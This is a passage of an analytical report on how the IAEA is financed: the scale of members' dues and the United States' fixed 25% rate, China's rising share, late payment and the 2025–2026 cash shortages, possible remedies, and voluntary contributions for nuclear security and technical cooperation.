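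The UN lowered its ceiling from 25% to 22% at the end of 2000, after pressure from the US Congress, but the IAEA did not. The IAEA's *Scale of Members' Contributions* (1959), a resolution that still governs the calculation, may partly explain why. It exempts the largest payer from the coefficient, but this alone would leave the United States at its UN rate of 22%. It also bars increases in other members' percentages "as a consequence of any reduction" in the largest payer's percentage. A cut for the United States therefore has to be offset in some other way, such as by the dues of new members. In 2001 a cut of three points would have raised nearly everyone else's rate, which is probably why the American rate remained at 25%.

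The three percentage points that the United States pays above 22% come to €13.2 million in 2026. If it paid 22%, the coefficient would be almost exactly 1 and most other members would pay 4% more. China would pay an extra €3.4 million.

China's rate has moved in the opposite direction because its economy has grown much faster than the world's. On the UN scale, China paid about 1% in 2000, 7.9% in 2016 and 12.0% in 2019. The IAEA's *Barème des quotes-parts pour les contributions des États Membres au budget ordinaire* (2024) lists China's share for 2025 as 14.67%. For 2026 it is 19.24%. Together, the United States and China owe 44.2% for 2026, up from 39.7% for 2025.

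Because the total did not change, the €20.1 million increase in China's bill in 2026 reduced other members' bills by the same amount overall. Japan's fell by €4.7 million and France's by €1.9 million. Brazil's fell by €2.5 million, or 30%, because its UN rate had dropped sharply. The American bill changed by less than €3,000. As long as the United States has a fixed rate, its bill does not fall when another member's economy grows or rise when other members' rates fall.

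The fixed rate could cause a new dispute in 2029. China's UN rate is now within two points of the 22% ceiling. If it reaches the ceiling in the next scale, two states will share the highest rate, but the 1959 resolution refers to a single largest payer. Members would have to decide whether China should also pay 25% at the IAEA or keep the benefit of the coefficient and pay about 21%. At current totals, the difference would be about €17 million a year.

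### If the largest payer left

If the United States left the IAEA and the remaining members kept the total at €439.0 million, they would have to pay another €109.8 million on top of the €329.2 million they now owe, an increase of 33.3%. Canada's bill would rise from €10.7 million to €14.3 million, and China's from €84.5 million to €112.6 million.

The increase might be spread less evenly than that, because China would become the largest payer. If members exempted China from the coefficient, as the 1959 resolution provides, it would pay its UN rate of 20.004%, only slightly more than now, and the others would have to cover almost everything the United States used to pay. Members could instead charge China the 25% that they now charge the United States. The table compares these options with a Chinese departure.

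| Case, with the total unchanged | United States | China | Most other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States leaves, all dues rise equally | | +33.3% | +33.3% |
| United States leaves, China pays its UN rate | | +4.0% | +43.5% |
| United States leaves, China pays 25% | | +29.9% | +34.5% |
| China leaves, United States stays at 25% | No change | | +34.5% |

If China left, the typical member's bill would rise slightly more than if the United States left and the cost were shared equally, even though China pays less. This is because the American rate is fixed, so the other remaining members would have to cover all of China's share.

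None of these increases seems politically likely. The same governments refused a 3.8% price adjustment for 2026, and they would probably respond to the loss of a large payer by cutting the total. If the American dues were lost and no other member paid more, €329.2 million would remain. That would cover the €172.4 million for safeguards but leave only €156.8 million for other work that now receives €266.6 million in dues. A member can also cause much of this damage by staying in the agency but not paying.

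### What should decide a state's share

Most governments in the 1995 debate accepted that dues should follow capacity to pay. Russia called the scale of assessments an "objective and uncontroversial measure" of that capacity. China's governor said that capacity to pay was the only acceptable criterion for financing safeguards and that the size of a country's nuclear industry had no direct bearing on what it should contribute. He was defending shielding, which kept China's bill low at the time. Thirty years later, the same criterion has made China the second-largest payer.

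Using the UN scale also saves the IAEA from negotiating 180 national rates as well as the total budget. But UN rates are based on past income and last for three years, and the IAEA applies them a year late, so a country can face a large bill after its economy has weakened.

The UN ceiling departs from capacity to pay, because it applies only when the formula would charge a state more. Its main justification is that no organisation should depend too heavily on one government. But even with the US rate at 25%, losing the American contribution would be a severe blow, and each percentage point cut from that rate would cost the other members €4.4 million. A lower ceiling might make the American share easier to defend in Congress, but it would make the scale less fair to poorer members, and the IAEA would still depend on the United States.

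The IAEA once had a second cap, under which no member could pay more per inhabitant than the largest contributor did. It protected small rich countries until the General Conference abolished it in the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Members' Contributions for 1978* (1977). Norway now pays about 49 cents per inhabitant, the United States 32 cents and China 6 cents. These sums are so small that the old cap is hard to justify as protection from hardship.

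In 1995, other governments wanted to charge states for the nuclear activity that the IAEA inspects. Mexico proposed dividing the safeguards bill into three parts. The five nuclear-weapon states would keep paying at least what they already paid, about half of the total. Every inspected state would pay for its own inspections, and the states without nuclear weapons would share the rest according to the UN scale. Nigeria and Malaysia also wanted countries with more nuclear activity to pay more. This would appeal to a country with no reactors, which otherwise helps pay for inspecting other countries' profitable nuclear industries.

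South Korea's representative objected that inspections benefit every state that wants assurance about its neighbours, as well as the state inspected. The objection is strong, because an inspection is more like a public audit than a service the inspected state buys, and a fee would give governments a financial reason to resist additional visits. The fee would also fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only them to accept safeguards. Mexico's first component was meant to correct for this, but it charged the nuclear-weapon states for their status, regardless of what the IAEA inspected there. Linking contributions to nuclear activity could still be reasonable for routine costs that grow with a country's industry, such as checking the fuel at each new reactor. Members would then have to agree on which costs are routine, and the chairman of the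 1995 working group had already reported that such a formula would be difficult to devise.

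## Collecting the dues and coping with late payment

Members' dues are payable in full on 1 January or 30 days after they receive the Director General's request, whichever is later. Many governments, including those with the largest bills, pay months late. The IAEA has to pay salaries all year and keeps only a small reserve, so late payment can leave it short of cash even if almost every member eventually pays. It had such a shortage in 2023 and a more serious one in 2025 and 2026.

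### Late payment, arrears and withholding

A government pays late if it misses the due date but settles its bill before the end of the year. Any amount it still owes after 31 December becomes arrears. Withholding is deliberate non-payment for a political or legal reason, and withheld money also becomes arrears if it is still unpaid after that date.

The yearly accounts show the position on 31 December, so a payment that arrives on 30 December counts as collected even if the Secretariat was short of cash all autumn. According to the IAEA's *The Agency’s Financial Statements for 2024* (2025), the Agency had collected 97% of the 2024 dues by the end of that year. Members still owed €48.8 million for 2024 and earlier years, equal to 11.5% of one year's dues. About €13 million of this must have been for 2024, which leaves some €36 million in older debts. The Agency counted only €21.5 million of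 unpaid dues as an asset, presumably because it doubts it will receive the rest. The totals do not distinguish governments that withhold dues on principle from those that cannot afford to pay.

Carlson and Tilemann point out that the only sanction for non-payment is loss of the vote. Under the Statute, a member cannot vote if its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the preceding two years. The General Conference may still let the member vote if it is satisfied that conditions beyond the member's control prevented payment. A war or the collapse of a country's banks might qualify.

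Losing the vote is a distant threat for a large payer. If the United States and China had paid nothing since the start of 2025, neither would lose its vote before January 2027. By then the United States would owe about €219.5 million and China about €148.9 million, together 84% of a full year's dues from all members. A state can also keep its vote indefinitely while owing almost two years' dues, if it pays each new bill. A government that pays every bill ten months late never comes near the two-year limit.

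Carlson and Tilemann think the rule has been enough to deter prolonged default. That may be true of smaller states, which get much of their influence from their vote in the General Conference. But the rule does nothing to stop states from paying late within the year, which has caused most of the recent trouble.

### The shortages of 2023 and 2025–2026

In September 2023 Rafael Grossi, the Director General, warned the Board of a serious cash problem caused by late dues. Enough members responded, some by paying the next year's dues early, that the Agency expected to finish the year without interrupting its work. But on 22 November Grossi reported that members still owed about €125 million, or 30% of that year's dues (Grossi, 2023, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). He called the improvement "not a permanent solution" and said the problem could recur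 in 2024.

The Agency collected a lot of money late in 2024. By 31 December, members had also paid €87.5 million of their 2025 dues in advance, 18% more than at the same point a year earlier.

In November 2025, Grossi reported another serious shortage to the Board. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), responded in its *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) that every EU member had paid in full for 2025 and all earlier years. AllMind AI's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, a machine-written summary of Grossi's speech, puts the overdue dues at roughly €135 million and mentions a risk to the payroll. Such a summary is weak evidence for an exact sum, but the figure is consistent with the €124.2 million still outstanding at the end of the year, which the EU reported to the Programme and Budget Committee in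 EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026).

The EU described this as nearly a third of the 2025 dues, although it is closer to 28%, and called the increase "unprecedented". Members owed two and a half times as much as a year earlier. The total was almost the same as Grossi's figure from November 2023, but that figure came before the December payments, whereas the 2025 total was what members still owed after them, going into the new year.

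The Agency nevertheless spent 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025. Its reserve was far too small to cover the missing dues, so it must have found cash elsewhere, most likely from early payments of the 2026 dues. If so, it had spent part of the money for 2026 before the year began.

In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members had not paid, including some of those with the largest bills, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The large bills matter far more than the number of members that have not paid, because many of the bills are tiny. According to Carlson and Tilemann, Grossi also warned that without significant payments soon, the Agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations, which include inspections.

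The Agency kept operating through August, and the General Conference met in September, so some money must have arrived or the Secretariat must have cut or postponed spending. But the crisis was not over, and on 9 September Carlson and Tilemann were still calling on the major contributors to resume paying in full and on time.

### How the United States and China pay

The United States pays late partly because of a change in its budgeting. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration postponed many payments to international organisations from the start of the calendar year until the next US fiscal year, which begins on 1 October. This saved money only in the year of the change, and it left the government paying bills about nine months after they fell due. To catch up, Congress would have to provide two years' dues in one year, which for the IAEA would mean a one-off extra payment of roughly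 €110 million. Congress also often passes its spending bills months after the fiscal year has begun, which can delay payment further.

With a few weeks left in fiscal 2025, the State Department told Congress on 11 September that it had paid the IAEA $83.4 million that fiscal year and intended to pay the $33.3 million it still owed (Guaglianone, 2025, *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter*). It did not intend to pay any of the $269.6 million it still owed to the United Nations regular budget.

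| Organisation | Still owed, $ million | Planned payment, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations regular budget | 269.6 | 0 |
| Food and Agriculture Organization | 117.6 | 78.2 |
| Organization of American States | 35.2 | 17.6 |
| IAEA | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 24 other organisations | 182.4 | 182.4 |
| Total | 638.1 | 311.5 |

Lack of money does not fully explain the zero for the United Nations, because the department planned to carry $95.7 million over into fiscal 2026. The administration had also asked Congress to cancel $521 million from the same account and was refusing to spend that money in the meantime. So the United Nations faced something very like withholding, while the IAEA's problem was late payment. The department had to wait 15 days after notifying Congress, so it could not commit the IAEA's $33.3 million before 26 September, nearly nine months after the usual due date.

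The two IAEA sums total $116.7 million, about one year's American dues at the exchange rates of the time. But fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, so some of the $83.4 million may have gone towards the 2024 bill. If so, the United States could have owed the IAEA much more for 2025 than the $33.3 million in the plan.

The IAEA's favoured position may not have lasted. An October 2026 brief for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described reported limits on funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies that the State Department had identified as advancing American national security (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). One is almost certainly the IAEA, and the other is presumably the chemical weapons agency. A week earlier, the Washington Post had reported that the United States had paid only about a fifth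 of its 2026 dues to the chemical weapons agency, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (2026, *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP*). ПРАЙМ gives no corresponding figure for the IAEA. If Washington paid both agencies the same share, the IAEA would have received about €22 million of its €109.8 million, but this is only an illustration.

China's budget calendar is less of an excuse for paying late. Its fiscal year is the calendar year, and its parliament approves the budget in March, which would explain a delay until spring but not until summer or later. Carlson and Tilemann write that both countries have "increasingly failed to make timely payments" and call the delays "bullying behaviour". They give no dates or amounts for either country, so their article is stronger evidence for the general charge than for any comparison between the two.

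Late payment by China also does more damage than it used to, because the rise in China's bill for 2026 equals more than two weeks of the Agency's spending. Even if China pays on the same date as before, the Agency now has to cover that much more spending without China's money.

The size of the debt at the end of 2025 suggests that more than one large payer was behind. If the United States had cleared its 2025 dues, the debt would have been only €113.2 million even if China had paid none of its own and nobody had paid any of the €48.8 million left over from 2024. That is €11 million less than members owed. Medium-sized payers could have owed the difference, although EU members had all paid, and Carlson and Tilemann name Japan, South Korea and Australia among those that pay in full and on time. It seems more likely that the United States still owed part of its bill, because the assumptions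 about China and the old debts are extreme.

### Withholding for political reasons

The best-known case of withholding at the IAEA began in September 1982, when the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq the year before. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its payments and its participation in the Agency. Congress then made further funding conditional on an assurance that Israel could participate fully as a member. The United States returned in early 1983, after Director General Hans Blix confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

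The suspension was arguably effective because it was short and tied to a specific demand, which the Agency could meet without changing any of its programmes. It also showed other governments that a vote against Israel's membership rights could cost the Agency a quarter of its dues.

Two later American laws are less flexible. A 1990 law bars funds for the United Nations or any of its specialised agencies that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as a member state. A 1994 law bars contributions to any organisation affiliated with the United Nations that grants full membership as a state to a group without the internationally recognised attributes of statehood. The IAEA is not formally a specialised agency, but the 1994 law is probably worded broadly enough to cover it.

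UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, admitted Palestine in 2011, and the United States stopped paying its dues at once, although the Obama administration had wanted to stay involved. The United States lost its UNESCO vote two years later and resumed payments only after Congress passed a waiver in 2022.

Palestine was not an IAEA member when the Director General drew up the scale of assessments for 2026. The General Conference admits new members on the Board's recommendation, and the United States has no veto in either body. Other governments could therefore admit Palestine over American objections and trigger a cut-off of American funding that a president could not stop alone. Most of them know that UNESCO lost its American funding after admitting Palestine, which gives them a strong reason not to try.

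A legal bar of this kind would be much worse for the Secretariat than the usual American delay. When a payment is late, the Secretariat can postpone purchases until the money arrives in autumn. Under a legal bar, it would have to plan for a smaller budget, because it could not know when or whether Congress would change the law.

### How long the cash lasts

A simple model shows why the shortages tend to come in summer. Suppose the IAEA spends its €442.1 million regular budget evenly, at €36.8 million a month, and has no income apart from dues. Suppose also that every member either pays on 1 January or pays nothing until late in the year. The number of months that the cash lasts is then:

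12 × (share of dues paid in January) + (reserve ÷ monthly spending)

The United States and China owe roughly 45% of the dues. If both pay late and everyone else pays in January, the Agency has 55% of a year's money, enough to last 6.6 months (0.55 × 12), or until about 19 July.

The Working Capital Fund, which members finance with advances, is meant to cover expenses until dues arrive. It has stood at €15.2 million since 1997, enough for about 12 days at the current rate of spending. Grossi told the Board that this covers less than half a month of expenses, while the standard for UN organisations is at least one month. The Secretariat has proposed raising the fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, which would be €36.8 million.

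| Who pays late | No reserve | Present reserve, €15.2 million | Proposed reserve, €36.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers of 25% (the United States alone) | 9.0 months, end of September | 9.4 months, mid-October | 10.0 months, end of October |
| Payers of 45% (the United States and China) | 6.6 months, 19 July | 7.0 months, end of July | 7.6 months, 19 August |
| Payers of 45%, but they pay half in January | 9.3 months, 9 October | 9.7 months, 22 October | 10.3 months, 9 November |

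The first row is close to the situation the Agency has faced for decades. If only the United States is late and it pays in early October, the present reserve is just about enough. If China is late as well, the cash runs out more than two months earlier, and even the larger reserve would not last until the American fiscal year begins. To reach the end of October with 45% of the dues missing, the Agency would need a reserve of 3.4 months' spending, or €125 million, which is more than eight times the present fund.

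In June 2026 Grossi forecast that the money would last until mid-August, about two weeks longer than in the model with the present reserve. The Agency needs about €276 million to operate until then. If every member except the United States and China had paid in full, their dues and the reserve would have provided about €260 million. Many had not paid, so at least €16 million, and probably more, must have come from somewhere else. The two largest payers may have paid part of their bills, other members may have settled old debts, or the Secretariat may have slowed its spending.

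Real conditions can also be worse than in the model, which assumes that all the dues for the new year are available on 1 January. The advance payments held at the end of 2024 were nearly six times the size of the Working Capital Fund, so they could be a much larger cushion. But if the Secretariat spends €40 million of such payments to get through December, the next year's cash runs out about a month sooner. Heavy arrears in one year therefore make a shortage more likely in the next, even if members pay no later than before.

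### Possible remedies

The European Union supports raising the Working Capital Fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and members are due to discuss the details in 2027. The increase would require €21.6 million. If members split this by the scale of assessment, the United States would owe €5.4 million, China €4.2 million and Canada about €530,000. These would be one-off advances, so they would not raise the frozen budget total.

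The states whose delays make the reserve necessary would owe 44% of the increase. If they paid this late too, the other states would contribute only about €12 million, enough for ten more days. Japan or Germany might also reasonably ask why it should pay more because others do not pay on time. A larger reserve could also make it easier to pay late, by removing some of the pressure that produced the payments in autumn 2023. Still, €21.6 million is a modest price for nearly three more weeks of salaries and inspections, and the Fund has stayed the same size for almost thirty years. The increase seems worth making, but it would not have prevented the shortage of 2026.

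Payment in instalments would help more than a larger reserve. If the United States and China paid half their dues in January and the rest late in the year, the cash would last 2.7 months longer, compared with 0.6 months with the larger reserve. The United States would need only half of the one-off €110 million that a full return to punctual payment would require. Even this would be hard to get from an administration that is trying to cancel money for international organisations, and the IAEA cannot insist on it. The IAEA already urges members to tell it by 1 January when they will pay, which helps the Secretariat foresee a cash shortage if the largest payers reply and pay when they said they would.

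Some organisations charge interest on late payments. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, says it charges 3% a year from the fourth month of the financial year and 6% from the seventh. At those rates, the United States would owe the IAEA about €3.0 million in interest if it paid its entire 2026 bill of €109.8 million at the end of October. But a government that borrows at 4% would save about €3.7 million by keeping that sum for ten months, so the rates would have to be higher to make paying on time cheaper. A government that doesn't pay its dues may also not pay the interest. The ITU had calculated CHF 2.3 million in interest on arrears by the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't show how much it collected.

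A stricter voting rule would have a similar weakness. Halving the limit to one year's dues would suspend the vote sooner for a government that had stopped paying altogether, but it would still not affect one that pays each bill in November. A rule that suspended the vote after, say, six months' delay would affect the United States almost every year, so members would be unlikely to adopt or enforce it. It would also require amending the Statute, which is slow for any change and especially unpromising when the largest payers are the targets.

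The United Nations tried another approach in June 2026, when it changed its rule on returning unspent money. Under the old rule, it had to credit members with the unspent part of its budget, even if the money was unspent because some members had not paid. It could therefore return money it had never received, which reduced its income in a later year. Ending that practice is sensible, but it does not make members pay sooner. In October, Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) still described a liquidity crisis that efficiency gains would not resolve without timely payment of dues.

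The IAEA would gain very little from a similar change, because it spends nearly all of its regular budget. In 2025 it left 0.2% unspent, or about €0.9 million. Even in 2024, when it spent 98.2%, the remainder was between €7 million and €8 million, enough to cover about six days of spending.

Emergency savings do not make the cash last much longer either, because most of the budget goes on salaries. If the United States and China paid late and the Secretariat stopped all spending on 1 July except salaries and shared building costs, then with the present reserve the cash would last about a week longer. By the time it ran out, inspectors would have been unable to travel for more than a month.

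If the IAEA borrowed from a bank to cover late payments, the interest would be a cost to all members. American appropriations laws have long barred using contributions to pay the United States' share of interest on such loans, so the members that had paid on time would have to cover that share.

At the end of 2024 the Agency held €931.4 million in cash and investments, more than two years of the regular budget, but most of it belonged to funds with separate purposes. Extrabudgetary programmes had net assets of €399.7 million, the Technical Cooperation Fund had €153.9 million, and a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supplies fail had €71.6 million. The regular budget fund had net liabilities of €124.9 million, largely because of future health insurance for retired staff. If the Secretariat used the other funds to cover late dues, it would be lending late payers money that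 governments gave for cancer treatment or nuclear security. Donors who learned of this might well hesitate to give again.

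## Raising voluntary money for what the dues do not cover

Governments and a few other donors gave the IAEA €248.4 million in voluntary cash in 2024, equal to 59% of that year's dues. In its accounts, the IAEA divides this into €120.4 million of extrabudgetary money for programmes in the regular budget, €92.2 million for the Technical Cooperation Fund and €35.8 million of extrabudgetary money for development projects. Governments do not lose their vote if they decline to contribute.

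### How governments give

The Secretariat lists each programme's unfunded activities in the budget, and its staff present individual projects to possible donors. An interested government makes an offer, then settles the amount, purpose and period in an agreement with the Secretariat. The Board can accept this money because the General Conference authorised it to do so in one of its first resolutions, according to Mayhew and Kirsten.

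Donors can give money for a narrow purpose. One Canadian contribution to the Nuclear Security Fund, listed in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, is for helping countries consider security when they plan small modular reactors, protect radioactive material in transport and deal with cyber threats to nuclear facilities. If the Secretariat decided that guarding radiation sources in hospitals was more urgent, it would presumably need Canada's consent to spend the money on that.

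The Agency may have to meet a donor's conditions before it can count the money as income. Until then, it records the money as deferred revenue. At the end of 2024 it held €38.1 million in deferred revenue from Canada, probably because it had not yet met Canada's conditions. That sum did not include dues that Canada had paid in advance.

Extrabudgetary projects need accountants, recruiters and buyers, so the Secretariat charges donors for "programme support costs". If the charge were 7% of project costs, a €1 million contribution would pay for about €935,000 of work. If the charge is too low, the regular budget has to subsidise the donors' projects. In 2025, 68% of the money from this charge went to the Agency's management and administration programme and 32% to the other programmes, according to EEAS. The EU also noted a gap between the income from the charge and the spending it is meant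 to cover, and asked the Secretariat to bring the spending into line with the income.

Donors then want to know what their money achieved. Canada's agreements list expected results, and in 2024 the Secretariat prepared charts for 17 donors to the Nuclear Security Fund showing how it had used their contributions, according to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Review 2025.

Most of the cash is tightly earmarked. In 2024 only €3.9 million of the contributions to the Nuclear Security Fund, or 9%, was loosely earmarked, meaning that the Secretariat could use it anywhere in the nuclear security programme. In 2023 the figure was €2 million, or 8%.

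Governments can also give goods and services instead of cash. According to the Agency's accounts, these gifts were worth €10.2 million in 2024, including €7.5 million for the use of its Vienna offices, which Austria provides. Some governments lend staff, known as cost-free experts, who work for the Secretariat while their own government pays them.

Since 1977, governments have run national support programmes for safeguards. Mayhew and Kirsten counted 23 in 2023. A government might pay one of its own laboratories to develop an instrument for inspectors, or organise training for them. When it gives cash instead, it usually earmarks the money for a task on the Agency's published lists of safeguards needs. The Agency gets help from laboratories it could never afford to run itself, but it relies on each government to keep its programme going.

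The accounts probably leave out most of the value of lent staff and laboratory work, so the real value of voluntary support is likely to be well above the official total. Without the offices Austria provides, the recorded gifts in kind come to only €2.7 million, and this has to include the Agency's premises in Monaco and all donated equipment.

### Two programmes in the 2026 plan

The IAEA's plan for 2026 relies on voluntary money to very different degrees from one programme to the next.

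| Programme, € million | Regular budget | Unfunded, donors sought | Technical cooperation | Share from outside the regular budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | 7.3 | 43.0 | 0 | 85% |
| Nuclear safety | 35.7 | 19.0 | 34.1 | 60% |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 49.2 | 28.6 | 75.0 | 68% |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 24.2 | 19.3 | 48% |
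| Nuclear verification | 172.4 | 51.3 | 0 | 23% |
| Policy, management and administration | 98.1 | 18.6 | 0.7 | 16% |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.7 | 3.0 | 0 | 9% |
| Total | 442.1 | 187.6 | 129.1 | 42% |

(The figures include capital spending. The budget treats nuclear safety and nuclear security as one programme, and the row for safety includes the small costs that they share.)

Nuclear security depends on donors far more than any other area of the IAEA's work. The regular budget provides €7.3 million for it, and the IAEA seeks another €43.0 million from donors. The agency seeks more for nuclear verification, €40.2 million for operations and €11.1 million for capital projects, but the regular budget provides €171.4 million for operations and €1.0 million for capital. Without donations, verification would have 77% of its planned money and nuclear security 15%.

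A shortage of donors for verification mainly delays equipment, research and training, because dues have to pay for the inspections themselves. In nuclear security, a shortage would reduce the direct help that states receive, since donors pay for much of it. In 2024 the Agency lent 404 pieces of radiation detection equipment to five countries and donated equipment to six. It also helped with security at six large public events, including the UN climate conference in Azerbaijan.

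One small part of verification relies mostly on donors. The regular budget provides €3.2 million for "other verification activities", which are separate from ordinary safeguards, and the remaining €5.0 million, 61% of the total, has to come from donors.

### What donors gave in 2024

In 2024 the Agency received much less than it sought for its unfunded activities. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, the draft plan for that year included €189.4 million of unfunded work. Donors provided €120.4 million for the programmes in the regular budget, equal to 64% of the unfunded amount. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because a contribution recorded in 2024 can pay for work in later years and members may have changed the draft. The 2026 plan includes almost as much unfunded work, €187.6 million. If donors give as much as they did in 2024, contributions will fall about €67 million short.

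For development aid, by contrast, the Secretariat's 2026 forecasts for the Technical Cooperation Fund and for extrabudgetary money are both very close to 2024 income. The plan therefore combines realistic forecasts for this work with a long wish list for everything else.

The €43.0 million sought for the Nuclear Security Fund in 2026 is 30% more than the €33 million the Fund spent in 2024, its highest spending in at least five years. Spending is the safest comparison because the income figures conflict. If €3.9 million was 9% of contributions in 2024, the total was about €43 million, which would match the 2026 plan. The same calculation gives about €25 million for 2023, which implies that contributions rose in 2024, but the financial statements show that they fell by €4.2 million. Contributions are evidently counted differently in the two documents.

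The next table lists the ten governments that gave the most extrabudgetary money in 2024, excluding the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia, which each gave slightly more than China. The accounts record some contributions before the cash arrives, and at the end of 2024 donors still owed €16.7 million in extrabudgetary contributions, of which the United Kingdom owed €4.5 million.

| 2024, € million | Dues | Technical Cooperation Fund | Extrabudgetary | Share of all extrabudgetary money |
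|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 105.8 | 23.7 | 62.8 | 40% |
| Japan | 32.7 | 7.4 | 27.4 | 18% |
| Australia | 8.6 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 17.8 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 6% |
| France | 17.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4% |
| South Korea | 10.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 3% |
| Canada | 10.7 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2% |
| Germany | 24.9 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2% |
| Russia | 7.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2% |
| China | 62.1 | 14.1 | 2.3 | 1% |
| All donors | 423.3 | 92.2 | 156.2 | 100% |

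Extrabudgetary money is more concentrated than the dues, with two governments providing 58% of it. Australia gave more than it owed in dues, while Japan gave 84 cents for every euro of dues and China gave 4 cents. China's dues have risen steeply since then, but its voluntary contributions were in the same range as those of the Netherlands.

### American voluntary money

The United States gave €86.5 million in voluntary money in 2024, counting the Technical Cooperation Fund, or about $94 million at the exchange rate used in the accounts. The Congressional Research Service lists $94.8 million for each fiscal year from 2017 to 2020, so American support seems to have been steady for most of a decade. Congress also generally provides $15–20 million a year for the IAEA through other parts of the government, mainly the Department of Energy.

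The Technical Cooperation Fund received 27% of the voluntary money in 2024. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2021 that most voluntary money went to the Fund, but its own figure of just over $240 million since 2010 suggests about a quarter.

American voluntary contributions probably did not collapse in 2025. The Agency's voluntary income that year was about €246 million, between 1% and 5% less than in 2024, depending on whether gifts in kind are included. The United States had provided roughly a third of the 2024 total, so income would have fallen much further if it had stopped giving and other donors had not replaced the money. The totals do not rule out a smaller American cut.

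The limits on American funding that Stricker described in October 2026 make the outlook less certain. They could affect voluntary payments, dues or both. Congress funds the two from separate accounts, so it can cut one without cutting the other. Voluntary money is easier to cut, because the United States would not build up arrears or risk losing its vote.

### Why nuclear security came to depend on donors

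After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments worried that terrorists might steal nuclear material or attack a nuclear plant, and the Board approved a larger role for the IAEA in preventing this. In March 2002 the Director General set up the Nuclear Security Fund to pay for it. Mayhew and Kirsten describe four options that the Agency considered:

- voluntary contributions without a target
- voluntary contributions with a suggested amount for each member
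- a special fund financed by compulsory contributions
- money from the regular budget

The Agency chose the first option, which required the least of its members. Interested governments could start paying immediately, without first persuading everyone else to pay higher dues. But it gave nuclear security a weaker financial basis than technical cooperation, which at least has a target for contributions.

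When the Fund began, some members expected that nuclear security would eventually need predictable money from dues. Since 2009 the regular budget has paid a small part of the programme's operating costs, but members have never agreed to raise that share by much.

Developing countries have resisted the change, partly because of the budget ceiling. Moving the €43.0 million into the regular budget would increase that budget by 9.7%. If members refused to raise the total, the money would have to come from other programmes. €43.0 million is nearly as much as the operational regular budget provides for nuclear techniques such as cancer treatment and crop breeding, which many developing countries care more about. Their own bills would hardly change. Burundi, for example, would pay about €430 a year towards the €43.0 million, while China would pay €8.3 million and the United States €10.7 million.

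The rich countries have not solved the problem either, because their campaigns raised money without changing who is responsible for providing it. Between 2010 and 2016 the United States and other governments held four Nuclear Security Summits, and The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the pledges made there with a consistent rise in the IAEA's funding for nuclear security. At an IAEA conference in February 2020, governments announced another $20 million.

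Only 48 member states have ever contributed to the Fund. The IAEA's *Contributions* page reports contributions of between a few thousand euros and more than €11 million. The Fund had 38 donors in 2024, but 16 of them were non-governmental. The Agency believes it needs new donors to sustain its help to states.

In March 2026 the European Union (2026) told the Board that some parts of the nuclear security programme had a significant shortfall, and asked other donors to give more. In May it complained that nuclear security was still "overly reliant" on extrabudgetary money. The EU has contributed nearly €67 million since 2003, or around €3 million a year. Its latest contribution is €7.2 million for 2024–2027, part of which is for Ukraine and a fellowship programme.

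The complaint is justified, but the EU also agreed to support the frozen budget for 2027. As long as the total cannot rise, members can fund more nuclear security work from the regular budget only by cutting something else. The EU's request for more donors is therefore the only part of its position that could bring in money soon.

### The Technical Cooperation Fund and the Peaceful Uses Initiative

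The Technical Cooperation Fund shows that a voluntary fund with a target and suggested shares can do almost as well as compulsory dues. Grossi told the Board in March 2025 that the fund's rate of attainment, the percentage of the target that members pay for a year, was 95% in 2024. The Agency had collected 97% of its compulsory dues by the end of that year.

Of the 177 members in 2024, 111 paid their full share or more, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing, according to the IAEA. Yet the unpaid shares came to only 5% of the target, so most of the 50 must have had very small shares.

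Some wealthy governments did not pay. The accounts show no contribution from New Zealand or Iceland in 2024. Spain gave €470,000, less than a quarter of what Australia gave, although their dues are almost the same. Iran gave nothing, although its share would have been only about €340,000. In 2026 it complained that technical cooperation depends on voluntary money. Sanctions may have made it difficult for Iran to transfer the payment.

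Members have several reasons to pay. The Secretariat publishes the percentage of its share that each state has paid. Since 1997, under a "due account" mechanism, it has also considered a state's payment record when allocating money for projects and buying equipment or expert services. A developing country that does not pay could therefore receive less help, and a rich one could lose orders for its companies. Donors also want developing countries to keep supporting spending on safeguards.

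Canada treats its share of the Technical Cooperation Fund almost as a debt. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026* describes a C$3.93 million payment as a "voluntary assessed contribution" that fulfils the country's "financial obligations". The payment is worth about €2.4 million, which is Canada's full share of the fund's €98 million target.

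This arrangement gives the Secretariat a reliable basis for planning. If the rate of attainment is lower than expected, the Agency may have to reduce the programme, but as of 2023 it had last done so in 2011. The Group of 77 nevertheless keeps asking for resources that are "sufficient, assured and predictable". The Fund is reasonably close to predictable, so the stronger complaint is that it is too small.

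Even a fully paid target would not cover every project the Board approves. Unfunded projects go on a waiting list and are called "footnote-a/" projects, after their mark in the programme documents. The Secretariat can start them if a donor funds them.

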